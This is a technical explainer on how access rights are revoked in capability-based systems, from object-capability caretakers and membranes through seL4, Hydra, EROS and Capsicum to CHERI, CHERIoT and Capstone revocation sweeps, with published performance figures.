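A caretaker blocks only the requests that go through it. Suppose the object for sending mail has an operation that creates a draft and returns it as a new object. The draft has its own operation for sending the finished message. On Monday, the mail program requests a draft, and the caretaker forwards the request and returns a direct reference to the draft. On Tuesday, the woman disables the gate. The program can no longer request new drafts, but it can still fill in Monday's draft and send it. If the draft also exposes a reference to its mailbox, the program can access the mailbox directly and no longer needs the caretaker.

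References can also leak if the program gives the mailbox an object to notify whenever mail arrives. A simple caretaker passes the mailbox a direct reference to that object, and the mailbox may use it to deliver direct references to new messages, each with its own reply operation. Miller therefore says that a simple caretaker is safe only when its creator can rely on the resource not to give clients direct access to itself.

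A membrane removes the need to rely on this. It begins as one caretaker and creates another for every object reference that crosses it in either direction. All of them share a single `enabled` flag. The main change to the code is a function that wraps whatever passes through:

```
wrap(thing):
    if thing is plain data, return it unchanged
    otherwise return a caretaker that, on receiving any request:
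        if enabled is false, refuses
        wraps each argument and forwards the request to thing
        wraps the answer and returns it
```

When the program asks for a draft, it now gets a caretaker for the draft. If the program asks the draft for its mailbox, the request passes through the caretaker, which wraps the mailbox before returning it. The notification object also gets a wrapper before it reaches the mailbox, and that wrapper wraps each new message on its way to the program. When the woman disables the gate, all these wrappers stop forwarding at once. According to Miller, this keeps the two sides apart even if both try to stay connected.

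Miller simplified his code and says that it is not yet efficient enough for practical use. It also cannot recognise objects that come back. If the program returns a draft to the mailbox, the code adds a second wrapper, and the mailbox receives its own object wrapped twice. In *What is a membrane?*, ezyang (2013) explains that a full membrane removes the wrapper when an object returns to the side it came from. Removing the wrapper skips a check, but only code on the object's own side can then reach the unwrapped object.

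According to ezyang, Mozilla relied on membranes extensively to control access between objects from different websites. In a comment on the same page, Miller says he coined the term but didn't invent the concept, which he traces to KeySAFE, a security design described in a 1989 report.

Google's Caja, which ran untrusted JavaScript, also relied on membranes. In *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) gave what they describe as the first general, machine-checked specifications of caretakers and membranes. Using the proof checker Coq, they also proved that some representative programs built on these patterns stay safe whatever untrusted code does with them. This is strong evidence that the patterns are sound, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in a browser's own membrane, which is a different and much larger program than the ones they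 verified.

### The dispute over whether capabilities can be revoked

Despite Redell's thesis, the belief that capability systems can't revoke access lasted for decades. In 2001, Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that when capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues answered this claim in *Capability Myths Demolished* with a caretaker built from two linked forwarders. Alice gives one to Bob and keeps the other. She can revoke Bob's access by making the one she kept drop its reference to the resource.

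The two sides disagree partly about what "access" means. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may use directly, from authority, which covers the effects it can cause directly or through other programs. If only permission counts, Bob never had access to the resource, so Alice had nothing to revoke. He had permission to use a forwarder, and he still has it. If authority counts, he had access and lost it. Authority is the better measure for the woman, because she wants the program's messages to stop going out and doesn't care what references it still holds.

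Miller and colleagues also explain why the claim that capabilities can't be revoked seemed plausible. People often describe capabilities as keys that open locked doors. In that model, people hold keys and doors don't, so nobody can build a door that forwards visitors to another door until its maker closes it. Revocation is therefore impossible. In an object system, however, the resource that Bob uses can itself hold references to other resources, which is all an intermediary needs. Miller and colleagues argue that all the major capability systems in practice work this way.

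Jerry Leichter objected to this answer on a cryptography mailing list in 2015. He praised the paper by Miller and colleagues but said that "it cheats a bit", because it meets complaints about capabilities by adding extensions to the model. This criticism is fair for link segments, which required a new type of capability in the underlying system. It applies less well to a caretaker in an object-capability language, because the caretaker is an ordinary object that any programmer can write.

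In the same thread, Peter Gutmann objected that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions, such as those he saw in the paper by Miller and colleagues, don't necessarily work in practice. His objection has some merit, because the two-forwarder example has one resource that returns no objects, while real programs exchange objects constantly and so need a membrane, which is harder to build and slower to run. But working systems of both kinds exist. The CAP-III system implemented revocation through forwarders, according to Miller and colleagues, and the browser membranes work on a much larger scale. Miller and colleagues also cite a way to improve speed by caching the result of following a chain of intermediaries, so that most requests can skip the intermediate steps.

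Intermediaries make it harder to find out who has access. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro observe that Bob wouldn't appear on such a list if Alice had given him only a caretaker, even though he could use the object through it. An officer who wanted to cut off everyone with access would therefore need to know who holds direct references, who can reach each intermediary, and what each intermediary forwards.

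### What gets past an intermediary

An intermediary has to be in place from the beginning. If the woman gave the program the real mailbox on Monday, creating a caretaker on Tuesday won't affect the reference the program already has. Rice makes a similar point about Miller's design in the mailing-list thread, saying that people who delegate a permission have to decide at that time how they will revoke it. Karp notes that some other capability systems, including those based on certificates, can revoke a permission directly, without a caretaker.

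The program may also have access that nobody deliberately gave it. In many languages, code can reach files or the network just by naming a standard library. Miller says Java is not an object-capability language because whoever loads a program can't withhold certain system classes from it, and some of those classes give access to the outside world. A mail program in such a language might open its own connection to the mail server, and if it had the woman's password, disabling the caretaker wouldn't stop it. The defence is a loader that starts a program with only the references its user chooses to supply. Miller calls this property loader isolation.

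The woman also has to trust the language runtime and its libraries, because memory corruption there could let the mail program change `enabled` or find the mailbox reference inside the caretaker. She can reduce this dependence by keeping the mailbox and its caretaker in a separate process, where memory corruption in the mail program can't reach them.

Even a sound membrane can't take back information. Numbers and text cross it unwrapped because data provides "only irrevocable knowledge", in the words of a comment in Miller's code. This matters most when the text is a permission. Miller and colleagues mention systems such as Amoeba, in which a capability is a string of bits that works like a password. A membrane that treated such a string as plain data would let it through, and the program could keep using it after the woman had disabled every wrapper. To prevent this, she would have to keep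 such strings from crossing the membrane or make whatever accepts them reject them.

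## Revoking through tables held by the operating-system kernel

A caretaker in a separate process is safe from the mail program's memory bugs only because the operating-system kernel stops one process from writing to another's memory. The kernel can also store each program's capabilities in a table in its own memory and let the program refer to them only by number, called a handle. If the woman's mail program uses handle 3 to send mail, entry 3 in its table identifies the mail server and records the right to send. A handle has meaning only within its program's table, so another program's handle 3 may refer to a printer.

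In *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, Levy reports that most capability systems kept capabilities in separate lists of this kind, which he calls C-lists. The main alternative was hardware that tagged capabilities so they could be stored among ordinary data.

### From a number to an action

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few basic jobs and leaves file systems, device drivers and everything else to ordinary programs. Suppose the mail server is one of those programs. It receives requests through an endpoint, a meeting point where the kernel passes a message from one program to another. To send mail, the woman's program calls the kernel with the text of its request and a handle, which on a 32-bit machine might be the number 06000000 in base 16. The kernel then works through these steps:

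1. It finds the program's top table. It keeps the location in its own record of the program, so the program can't substitute a different table.
2. It compares the first digit, 0, with a value stored alongside the table. If they differ, the call fails.
3. It uses the next two digits, 60, to pick one of the table's 256 slots. In ordinary decimal numbers this is slot 96.
4. If the slot held a capability for a further table, the kernel would continue there with the remaining digits. Here it holds a capability for the mail server's endpoint, so the search ends.
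5. It checks that this capability includes the right to send.
6. It delivers the request, or makes the program wait until the mail server is ready for it.

If slot 96 is empty, or its capability lacks the right to send, the kernel reports a missing capability and delivers nothing. Emptying the slot therefore revokes the permission. The program can't skip the check, because it can reach the endpoint only through the kernel.

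Suppose an intruder exploits a memory bug that lets him write anywhere in the mail program's memory. He can change the text of a message, or swap the handle for another so that the program acts on a different object it has access to. The kernel carries out these requests because the program holds the permissions. A kernel table doesn't prevent the misuse of permissions that haven't been revoked, which is a good reason to give a program few of them.

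On Tuesday, a supervising program that acts for the woman empties slot 96. The intruder can still put any number into the mail program's memory, but each one leads either to a capability the program still has or to a failed lookup. He cannot restore the missing entry because it was in kernel memory, where he cannot write. The kernel adds a capability to a table only when a program creates an object or when an existing holder copies the capability or passes it on. So the mail program can recover the right to send only if another holder still has it.

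If the supervisor later puts a new capability in slot 96, a program that still remembers the old number may use the new capability by mistake. The supervisor can avoid this by leaving the slot empty, which uses a little memory.

### Hydra's aliases

Hydra, which Carnegie-Mellon University built in the 1970s, is one of the best-known early systems of this kind. It was a kernel for a machine made of up to sixteen minicomputers. According to Levy's *The Hydra System*, every Hydra object could have a capability list (C-list), which only kernel operations could change.

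In *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, Cohen and Jefferson described how Hydra was to handle revocation with aliases, which they adapted from Redell's link segments. Like a link segment, an alias stands between Bob's capability and Alice's file, and Bob can add his own alias before he shares the file with Carol. Alice keeps a special right that lets her break the link between her alias and the file. She can later restore the link if she still has a capability for the file.

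Unlike link segments, aliases couldn't withdraw write access while leaving read access in place. Cohen and Jefferson thought this would matter mostly to someone who had granted write access by mistake, and that such a person would probably have forgotten to use an alias too. That person could instead copy the file, destroy the original and hand out the copy. This reasoning fits accidents better than it fits the woman's case, since she granted access deliberately on Monday and later changed her mind about part of it.

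Revocation through an alias also has a deliberate exception in Hydra. Normally, only the procedures that manage a type of object work on its contents. When Bob calls one of these procedures, the kernel gives it a stronger capability than his for the length of the call, and this capability bypasses the alias. Without the exception, Alice could break the link halfway through an update and leave the object in an inconsistent state. But a call already in progress can go on changing the object after she has revoked Bob's access, and she cannot find out from the kernel when it has finished. Type managers are also part of the trusted base, because a badly behaved one could share its power to obtain stronger capabilities, and Bob could then get a direct capability that outlasts the alias.

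Hydra could also limit access without a later act of revocation. Alice can remove the right called "environment" from a capability before she passes it to a procedure. The procedure can use the capability and pass it to other procedures it calls, but can't store it anywhere that lasts, and the kernel erases it when the call returns. Redell complained that Bob couldn't pass an uncopyable capability even to a program he called, and this method avoids that problem. However, it only suits permissions that last for one call, and the procedure can still copy the data.

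It is unclear how much the aliases were used. Cohen and Jefferson wrote that the implementation was not yet complete, and Levy, whose survey includes Hydra, credits only IBM's System/38 with attempting revocation. Some System/38 capabilities contained no rights. The machine looked up the rights in the process's profile, where an object's owner could later change them. This is partly a return to the access-control list, and each use of such a capability required an extra search.

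### Version counts in KeyKOS and EROS

KeyKOS and its redesign, EROS, can invalidate every capability for an object without finding any of them. Shapiro explains in *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004) that every object in EROS has a version number, as do most capabilities. A capability works only while its number matches the object's. Suppose the woman's outbox and all the capabilities for it are at version 7. When the supervisor revokes access, the kernel raises the outbox to version 8. Every copy of the capabilities still has version 7, so none of them work, including those the supervisor doesn't know about. A counter used this way is an epoch, because advancing it invalidates everything issued under earlier values.

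EROS uses a similar counter for single-use permissions. When one program calls another, the kernel issues a capability for sending the reply. That capability becomes void when its count no longer matches the counter.

The counter makes revocation simple on disk, but on a running machine the kernel must also invalidate table entries, as Brinkmann (2006) and Eric Northup described in a mailing-list exchange. A capability in active use leads to its object through an entry in a kernel table, which the kernel must invalidate. If the object is a piece of memory, the processor may also have page-table entries for it, which it uses without the kernel comparing version numbers. If the kernel changed only the counter, programs could keep reading and writing the memory through these entries. The kernel therefore records which page-table entries came from which object in an index called the depends table,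 and removes those entries as well.

A counter can also wrap around to an old value, and a capability from long ago could then match again. KeyKOS had a 16-bit counter and saved its whole state to disk every five minutes. Northup calculated that the counter would take over seven months to wrap around in the worst case, which is consistent with one advance per save. With 24 bits and a save every minute, it would take almost 32 years. The developers designed ways to clear out old counts and reuse them, but never needed to build one.

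The main drawback is that advancing the counter revokes every holder's access. The woman's mail program and birthday program would both lose access to the outbox, and the supervisor would have to issue the birthday program a new capability. Advancing the counter resembles the method Redell considered, in which an owner changes a file's identifier. EROS puts a forwarding object in front of the real one so that it can revoke one holder's access alone. Heiser (2002) describes a component that oversees the transfer of capabilities and inserts these forwarders, so that it can revoke them later when the policy changes. He also notes that there was no data on the overhead of this indirection.

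### seL4's derivation tree

seL4 takes the opposite approach and keeps track of the copies. Whenever a program copies a capability or makes a weaker version of it, the kernel records where the new one came from. These records form the capability derivation tree. The revoke operation deletes every capability derived from a chosen one, in every program's tables, and leaves the chosen one in place.

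seL4 normally allows only one level of copies below an original capability in the tree, so a copy of a copy becomes a sibling of the one it was made from. Suppose the supervisor holds the original capability for the mail server's endpoint and gives one copy to the mail program and another to the birthday program. If the mail program then passes a copy of its own to the calendar program, the calendar program's capability sits beside the mail program's in the tree rather than below it.

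| Holder | Copied from | Parent in the tree | After revoking from the original | After revoking from the mail program's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | (original) | (none shown) | remains | remains |
| Mail program | original | original | deleted | remains |
| Birthday program | original | original | deleted | remains |
| Calendar program | mail program's copy | original | deleted | remains |

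When the supervisor revokes from the original, every copy is deleted, including the calendar program's, although the supervisor never dealt with that program. The mail program can't take back what it passed on, because its own copy has no children and calling revoke on it does nothing. A developer raised this limit on the seL4 mailing list, in *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*. He wanted a middle holder to be able to revoke the capabilities of those below it without affecting anyone else. Redell's link segments and Hydra's aliases allow that.

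For endpoints, the supervisor can partly solve this problem by making a version of the original with a badge, a number that identifies the sender to the mail server. seL4 treats a badged capability as a new original with its own level of copies. So the supervisor makes one capability with badge 1 and another with badge 2, keeps both, and gives the mail program a copy of the first and the birthday program a copy of the second. If the mail program passes its capability on to the calendar program, the new copy also belongs under badge 1. Revoking from badge 1 then removes the mail and calendar programs' copies but leaves the birthday program's copy in place.

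The woman wants to revoke the agent's permission to send letters but let it keep reading her mailbox, and the kernel can't do this alone. It can check whether a program may write to a page of memory, but it handles requests to read the mailbox and requests to send a letter alike, as messages to the mail server. As Shapiro remarks about EROS, the kernel can't determine whether an object that another program implements is read-only. The mail server can use one endpoint for reading and another for sending, so that the supervisor can revoke only the second. The server's code must still refuse requests to send that arrive at the reading endpoint, so that code is also part of the trusted base.

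The supervisor can also prevent some of the copying. A program can include a capability in a message only if it has the "grant" right for the endpoint it is sending through. Without that right, the mail program couldn't have passed its capability to the calendar program in a message.

A revoke can stop partway if it deletes the last capability for the thread carrying it out, or the storage that holds the capability it started from. The manual advises designing systems so that neither can happen. For the woman, this means the supervisor must not depend on anything it may need to revoke. A message may be waiting at the endpoint when the supervisor revokes the capability. seL4 has a separate operation that cancels waiting messages with a given badge.

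### Unix file descriptors and Capsicum

Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS already have tables of this kind. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks the file's permissions, adds an entry to the program's table of open files and returns a small number called a file descriptor. The program uses that number for every later read or write. Shapiro lists file descriptors among his examples of capabilities, since each one names a file and carries the right to read it or to read and write it.

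File descriptors are also easy to pass on. A program can start another program that inherits them, or send one through a local connection, in which case the kernel adds an entry to the recipient's table. They are harder to take back, because closing the sender's descriptor leaves the recipient's open. Unix keeps no derivation tree and has no general operation for closing a descriptor in another program's table. Changing the file's permissions affects only later attempts to open it. The owner can kill the recipient, but this also stops everything else the recipient was doing. BSD systems have a `revoke` call, which they use mainly to clear a terminal before a new person logs in. It can't cut off one program without cutting off every other program that has the terminal open.

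The practical solution is to use a caretaker from the start. The woman's supervisor can hand over one end of a connection instead of a file's descriptor. A small process at the other end reads and writes the file on request, and can close the connection whenever she likes.

Capsicum, a set of extensions included in FreeBSD, makes descriptors more like the capabilities in seL4. A program can permanently enter a "capability mode" that stops it from opening files by their full names or reaching other resources through system-wide names. It can then use only the descriptors it has and whatever it can reach through them. Capsicum also attaches a detailed list of rights to each descriptor. A holder can remove rights from the list but can't add any. Both features help with revocation indirectly, because they reduce the access that might need to be revoked and close other routes to the same resource.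 But Capsicum doesn't add a way to withdraw a descriptor from another program that already has it.

### What the tables cost

Advancing a version count takes the same small amount of work however many copies exist. Clearing the processor's shortcuts takes more, but Northup explains that EROS limits this work because each section of the depends table holds at most 33 ranges of entries. When a section fills up, the kernel drops an existing entry and rebuilds it later if a program needs it. A hostile program could deliberately fill sections to slow others down. According to Northup, this overflow was also part of an overt communication channel in the KeyKOS and EROS specifications, which the later systems CapROS and Coyotos corrected.

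In seL4, by contrast, revoking takes longer the more copies there are, because the kernel deletes them one by one. It can pause between deletions to handle urgent events, so a long revoke needn't freeze the machine. But copies the kernel hasn't reached still work during a pause, and the woman can count on the revocation only once it has finished. Researchers have calculated sound worst-case execution times for the kernel, but these don't give one figure for revoking a tree of copies of any size.

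The supervisor can limit the size of the tree in advance. Each table has a fixed number of slots, and a program needs spare memory to create another table. If the supervisor gives the mail program one table of 256 slots and no spare memory, the program can hold at most 256 capabilities. On a 64-bit machine each slot takes 32 bytes, including its record of the derivation tree, so the table takes 8 kilobytes.

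Ordinary use of capabilities has become much faster since Hydra. Hydra ran on minicomputers with no hardware support for capabilities, and Levy reports that moving from one protected procedure to another took over 35 milliseconds. He points out that programmers faced with this delay write a few large procedures with broad permissions, which defeats the purpose of having small ones. By 2004, Shapiro could report that calls in EROS were usually not measurably slower than in L4, a family of kernels designed for speed.

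### If the kernel itself is compromised

The argument against keeping a disable flag inside the mail program also applies to the kernel's tables, because the kernel is a program with its own memory. An intruder who could write to kernel memory could refill slot 96 or make the kernel skip the lookup. Researchers have found harmful data races in the Linux kernel, so this worry is realistic. Several responses move the trusted base somewhere safer without removing it.

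One response is to make the kernel smaller. Shapiro, Farber and Smith (1996) reported in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* that their implementation needed less than 64 kilobytes of supervisor code. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, while Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. A small kernel has fewer places for mistakes, and people can realistically inspect all of it. But much of the reduction comes from moving code into ordinary programs, and the woman's revocation still depends on some of them. A faulty network driver in a separate program can't rewrite the kernel's tables, but it might still be able to send mail on its own.

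Another reply is mathematical proof. Researchers have produced a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code behaves as its formal specification requires. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality, meaning that a program can change and learn only what its capabilities allow. These proofs are far stronger evidence than testing. EROS had less of this evidence. Shapiro says that researchers had verified its method for confining programs but not the code that implemented it.

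The woman also has to trust the assumptions behind the proofs. The processor must work as its designers described it. The start-up code and some low-level code outside the proof must be correct, and something must stop devices that write directly to memory from overwriting the tables. The proofs apply only to certain processors and configurations, and they cover the kernel but not the supervisor. If the supervisor revokes from the mail program's copy instead of from the original, the kernel will behave as proven but delete nothing.

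A hypervisor, the layer beneath the operating system, can guard the kernel's tables against stray writes, as the guard beneath Windows did for process records. But the kernel has to change its tables often, so the hypervisor needs a way to distinguish proper changes from improper ones. A hijacked kernel may also bypass the table without changing it. To prevent that, the hypervisor must control the action itself, for example by handling all network traffic, and it then needs code that can interpret mail well enough to identify a message it should block. Adding such code makes the hypervisor larger and more like the kernel it was meant to guard.

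The remaining defense is to put both the record and the check on a separate machine. If the woman's mail provider keeps the list of programs that may send in her name, an intruder who controls her laptop's kernel can't edit that list. But if she revokes a permission from the laptop, the hijacked kernel can drop the request and show her a false confirmation, just as a hijacked management service could. It is safer to send the request from her phone and check the result there, though she must still trust the phone, the connection and the provider's own kernel.

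## Revoking capabilities stored in a program's own memory

Some processors let a program keep its capabilities in its own memory, among its ordinary data. The processor marks each genuine capability in a way that no program can imitate. A hijacked program can still write to that memory, which is how the disable flag failed, but it cannot forge a capability there. The best-known current design is CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a set of extensions that researchers have added to several kinds of processor.

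### Tags, bounds and permissions

On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number, and a program can try to use any number as an address. On CHERI, a program must present a capability for every access to memory. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes 128 bits. Half of them hold an address, and most of the rest hold permissions, such as reading and writing, and bounds, which are the lowest and highest addresses the program may reach with it. For every 128 bits of memory, the processor keeps a one-bit tag, which programs can't write to directly. The tag is 1 if those bits are a valid capability and 0 if they are ordinary data.

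Suppose the woman's mail software has a separate contacts component that keeps her address book in a 4,096-byte block of memory. The component gives the mail program a read-only capability for the block. The mail program can copy this capability, or make a narrower one that covers only 100 bytes. It can't widen the bounds or add permission to write, because no instruction does that. If an intruder uses a memory bug to overwrite the capability, the processor clears the tag as part of the write, even if he writes back the same 128 bits.

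CHERI can use sealing to help control actions that aren't memory accesses, such as sending mail. The holder of a sealed capability can keep it or pass it on, but can't use it to reach memory until a component authorized to unseal it does so. A sending component could create a small object to represent the permission to send, give the mail program a sealed capability for that object, and require it with every message. Revoking the permission would then mean invalidating the capability, as with the address book.

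### Finding every copy

Tags prevent forgery, but they don't help revoke a capability. By Tuesday, copies of the address-book capability may be in the processor's registers, in several parts of the mail program's memory and in a calendar component that shares the same process. Unlike seL4, CHERI doesn't record where each copy came from, so the system has to search for the copies. *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) explains that CHERI omits these records for the sake of speed and compatibility with modern processors.

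Researchers developed this search mainly to make memory safe to reuse. A C or C++ program gets memory from an allocator and frees it after use. If the program keeps a pointer to freed memory and the allocator reuses that memory for something else, the pointer leads to the new contents. *CHERIvoke* (Xia, Woodruff and colleagues, 2019) reports that attacks exploiting this mistake have overtaken buffer overflows in number and severity. An allocator on CHERI can prevent them by revoking every old capability to the freed memory before reusing it.

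The contacts component can use the same method to withdraw the address book. It copies the book to a new block, gives new capabilities to the programs that may still read it, erases the old block and frees it. Then a sweep removes the old capabilities:

1. The allocator puts the old block in quarantine, which means that it won't yet give the memory to anything else.
2. It marks the block in a revocation map, which has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory. The address book takes up 256 of these bits.
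3. When the quarantine reaches a set size, such as a quarter of the size of the rest of the allocated memory, a sweep begins. It examines all the registers and memory in the process that could contain a capability.
4. For each tagged item, the sweep finds the map bit for the capability's lower bound. If the allocator has marked that bit, the sweep clears the tag.
5. The allocator clears its marks and can reuse the block.

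The sweep uses a pointer's lower bound because it stays inside the block even when the pointer's current address moves outside. If the mail program narrows a capability to the last 100 bytes, the lower bound is still inside the block, so the sweep finds the capability. The program can't hide a copy by scrambling it or saving it as text, because the copy would lose its tag.

Redell rejected this kind of search because Alice would have needed control of Bob's memory, and copies of the capability might already have left it. On CHERI, the kernel searches the whole process. CheriBSD, a version of the FreeBSD operating system for CHERI, also stops programs from putting tagged capabilities in shared files, though a process that duplicates itself can still share some memory containing them with its duplicate.

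A sweep invalidates every capability for the old block, whoever holds it, much as advancing a version count does in EROS. The contacts component therefore has to issue new capabilities. Filardo and colleagues say that revoking only one branch of a chain of delegations would need extra software.

The mail program can also keep using its old capability until a sweep removes it, and Filardo and colleagues set no limit on how long that may take. They consider the delay tolerable for memory safety because the block is not reused in the meantime. The delay would matter more to the woman if her address book were still in the block, so the contacts component has to erase the block before freeing it.

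### Checking capabilities while a sweep is running

The simplest way to sweep is to pause the program until the sweep is complete. Otherwise, the program might copy an old capability from a page the sweep hasn't reached to one it has already searched.

*Cornucopia* (2020) shortened the pause by sweeping on a second processor core while the program ran. The system tracked the pages where the program stored capabilities during the sweep, then paused the program and searched those pages again. Filardo and colleagues report that these pauses could still last seconds for memory-intensive programs on the slow test hardware.

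Cornucopia Reloaded checks capabilities when the program loads them from memory. Each processor core and each page has a one-bit setting, and normally all these bits match. To start a sweep, the kernel briefly pauses the program, removes revoked capabilities from its registers and from the kernel's own records, and flips the bit in each core. The program then resumes. When it tries to load a capability from a page whose bit doesn't match, the processor interrupts it. The kernel sweeps that page, updates the page's bit and lets the program repeat the load. Meanwhile, a background thread sweeps the remaining pages.

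From the moment it resumes, the program can't load any capability to a block that the allocator marked before the sweep began, though such capabilities may still be in memory. If the allocator frees a block during the sweep, that block has to wait for the next sweep. The allocator keeps track with an epoch counter, which advances when a sweep starts and again when it ends. If the counter is at 4 when the allocator marks a block, no sweep is running, and the allocator can reuse the block once the counter reaches 6. If the counter is at 5, a sweep is under way, so the allocator must wait until the counter reaches 8.

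This still leaves a gap between freeing the block and starting the sweep. CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices such as sensors, closes this gap. Its processor looks up the revocation bit every time a program loads a capability (Amar, Chisnall and colleagues, *CHERIoT*, 2023). If the bit is set, the processor clears the tag before the capability reaches a register. Programs can't use a freed block once the call that frees it has returned. A sweep still has to remove the old capabilities before the allocator can reuse the block, but the woman wouldn't have to wait for the sweep.

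This works because a small device has so little memory that the map fits in fast storage next to the processor. OpenTitan's *CHERIoT Memory Subsystem Technical Specification* describes the same two parts: a filter that reads the map on every capability load and a separate engine that sweeps memory.

### What sweeping costs

The published slowdowns come from very different tests.

| Design | How the researchers tested it | Slowdown |
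|---|---|---|
| CHERIvoke, from Xia and colleagues | Simulated sweeps on an ordinary x86 computer, mostly with programs from the SPEC CPU2006 test suite | 4.7% on average, 51% at worst |
| *Cornucopia* | A CHERI processor on a reconfigurable chip, with compatible SPEC CPU2006 programs | Under 2% on average, 8.9% at worst |
| Cornucopia Reloaded, from Filardo and colleagues | Morello, Arm's experimental CHERI processor, with eight SPEC CPU2006 programs | 29.4% at worst |
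| CHERIoT, from Amar and colleagues | Two small processors, Flute and Ibex, with the CoreMark test | 5.7% on Flute and 21.3% on Ibex, including the cost of capabilities |

The CHERIvoke figures are estimates. The x86 computer had no tags, so Xia and colleagues treated any number that could be a valid address as a pointer. They timed sweeps over ten snapshots of each program's memory and multiplied the average time by the number of sweeps the program would have needed. They also let the quarantine grow to a quarter the size of the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs. A larger quarantine means fewer sweeps but uses more memory.

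The table's results for Reloaded and its predecessor, Cornucopia, come from different machines, so Reloaded's worse result doesn't show that it is slower. When Filardo and colleagues rewrote Cornucopia for Morello, its worst slowdown was 29.7%, slightly higher than Reloaded's. Both the processor and the software had changed, so the comparison doesn't show why the figure rose so far above 8.9%. Morello is a desktop-class computer, so its results are probably a better guide for anyone planning to use the method on a laptop. These results exclude any slowdown from CHERI itself, since the programs used CHERI capabilities both with and without revocation.

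Reloaded's main advantage is its shorter pauses. In a database test with nearly fifteen sweeps a second, all but the slowest 1% of transactions finished within 27 milliseconds of the median with CHERIvoke's method, just under 10 with Cornucopia and 5.4 with Reloaded. In a test of a busy message server, Reloaded cut the average pause from 8.7 milliseconds to 0.3, but throughput fell by about 13% with either design. The slowest 0.1% of messages took nearly ten times as long as without revocation. Filardo and colleagues suspect that the sweeping threads were competing with the server for processor time.

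CHERIoT's check at each load added nothing to running time on the Flute processor because it fitted into work the processor was already doing. On Ibex, which has a shorter pipeline, the check raised the slowdown from 13.2% to 21.3%. Amar and colleagues consider these worst-case figures because two known faults in their compiler slowed the code.

lowRISC's *Memory safety features impact on Ibex based processor area* estimates that CHERIoT's extra circuitry makes the Ibex core 57% larger but adds only about 1% to the area of a complete secure microcontroller.

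Work from 2026 still treats Reloaded as the design to improve on. *CHERI-D* (2026) calls it the state of the art but points out that some programs fill the quarantine quickly, which triggers frequent sweeps. Even on a separate core, a sweep uses memory bandwidth and displaces useful data from caches. *PICASSO* (2026) calls sweeping "the most contested aspect of CHERI" and proposes coloured capabilities. *PoisonCap* (2026) replaces the separate revocation map with tagged markers in the memory itself.

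Filardo and colleagues had suggested that the allocator give each block and its capabilities a matching colour, which is a small number. When the program frees a block, the allocator changes the block's colour, so old capabilities stop working at once because their colour no longer matches. The system needs to sweep only when a block has used up all its colours. They thought this could reduce the overhead of revocation by an order of magnitude.

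### Lending and recalling memory in Capstone

*CAPSTONE* (Yu, Watt and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design that avoids searching for copies by adding linear capabilities, which a program can move but not copy. When a program moves one, the processor erases the original. The holder has exclusive access to the memory because nobody else can have a usable capability for it.

Before lending the memory, the holder can create a revocation capability, which gives no access to the memory but can cancel the loan whatever the borrower has done with the linear capability. Suppose the woman's supervising program has a linear capability, L, for a block of memory. It lends the block to the mail program for writing drafts, and the mail program then lends it to the calendar program.

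| Step | Supervisor holds | Mail program holds | Calendar program holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor creates revocation capability R1 | L and R1 | nothing | nothing |
| It moves L to the mail program | R1 | L | nothing |
| The mail program creates R2 and moves L to the calendar program | R1 | R2 | L |
| The supervisor recalls the block with R1 | a write-only capability | nothing valid | nothing valid |
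| It overwrites the whole block | a new linear capability | nothing valid | nothing valid |

The recall cancels R2 as well as L, because otherwise the mail program could use R2 to take the block back. If the mail program had used R2 first, it would have recalled the block from the calendar program, and the supervisor could still have used R1. Each lender can therefore undo its own loan, which a holder of an ordinary copy in seL4 can't do.

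The supervisor has to overwrite the block before reading it because the calendar program may have left private data there. A linear loan is therefore unsuitable for the address book, since the supervisor couldn't read the book while it was on loan and recalling it would mean erasing it. Instead, the supervisor can create a revocation capability, convert its linear capability into an ordinary one that programs can copy, and hand out read-only copies. A recall then cancels all the copies and returns the address book intact.

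The processor keeps a tree of validity records in an area of memory that software cannot access. Each capability contains the number of its record, and the processor checks that record whenever a program uses the capability. Creating R1 inserts a record above L's in the tree, and revoking with R1 invalidates every record below that one. Copies of an ordinary capability share a record, so the processor can revoke all of them without locating them.

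*Scaling CHERI Use After Free Protection to Millions of Allocations* (Nyman and Gülmez, 2026) presents sweeping as the tradeoff for avoiding this sort of indirection. CHERI doesn't have to look up a separate record each time a capability is used, but it has to find the capability's copies later. Capstone avoids that search by looking up a record at each use, much as a kernel does with its table. It also can't reuse a record's number while an old capability still refers to it, so the proposed processor counts the remaining references to each record.

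Yu and colleagues estimated the slowdown by simulating a simple 1 GHz processor. It ranged from zero to 50.9% across programs from SPEC CPU2017 and was highest in programs that updated the reference counts often. They modelled only the work on validity records, and the test programs weren't written for Capstone. They expect better results from programs that use linear capabilities, since moving one between registers doesn't change a reference count. They have proved the design's security properties in a formal model but have not built a hardware version.

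### What has to stay out of the program's reach

A capability can safely stay in its holder's memory, provided that the holder can't stop others from invalidating it or reverse the change afterwards. A hijacked mail program can overwrite its own capability, but this only destroys it. Once a sweep has cleared the capability's tag, the program can't set it again, and in Capstone it can't restore a cancelled validity record. Tags are therefore an exception to the argument for keeping revocation records outside the program, which rested on the assumption that code able to write to a piece of memory could change any record stored there.

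The revocation map needs the same protection. If the mail program could write to it, it could remove the allocator's marks before a sweep and keep its old capabilities. CHERIoT gives only the allocator access to the map. Cornucopia's design also restricts access, but Filardo and colleagues say both the original experiments and their own bypassed the restriction for convenience. The timings in the table therefore come from a less secure setup than the woman would need. Filardo and colleagues expect a properly integrated allocator to spend less time on this bookkeeping than their temporary one did.

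She also needs to keep the allocator out of the mail program's control. Xia and colleagues include it in the trusted base, and Kurd (2026), in *MMU based revocation*, makes it responsible for marking memory, starting sweeps and deciding when to reuse a block. In CHERIvoke's threat model, the programmer is honest but makes mistakes that an outsider exploits. Xia and colleagues say that a system for components that distrust one another would also have to prevent them from improperly freeing memory they share.

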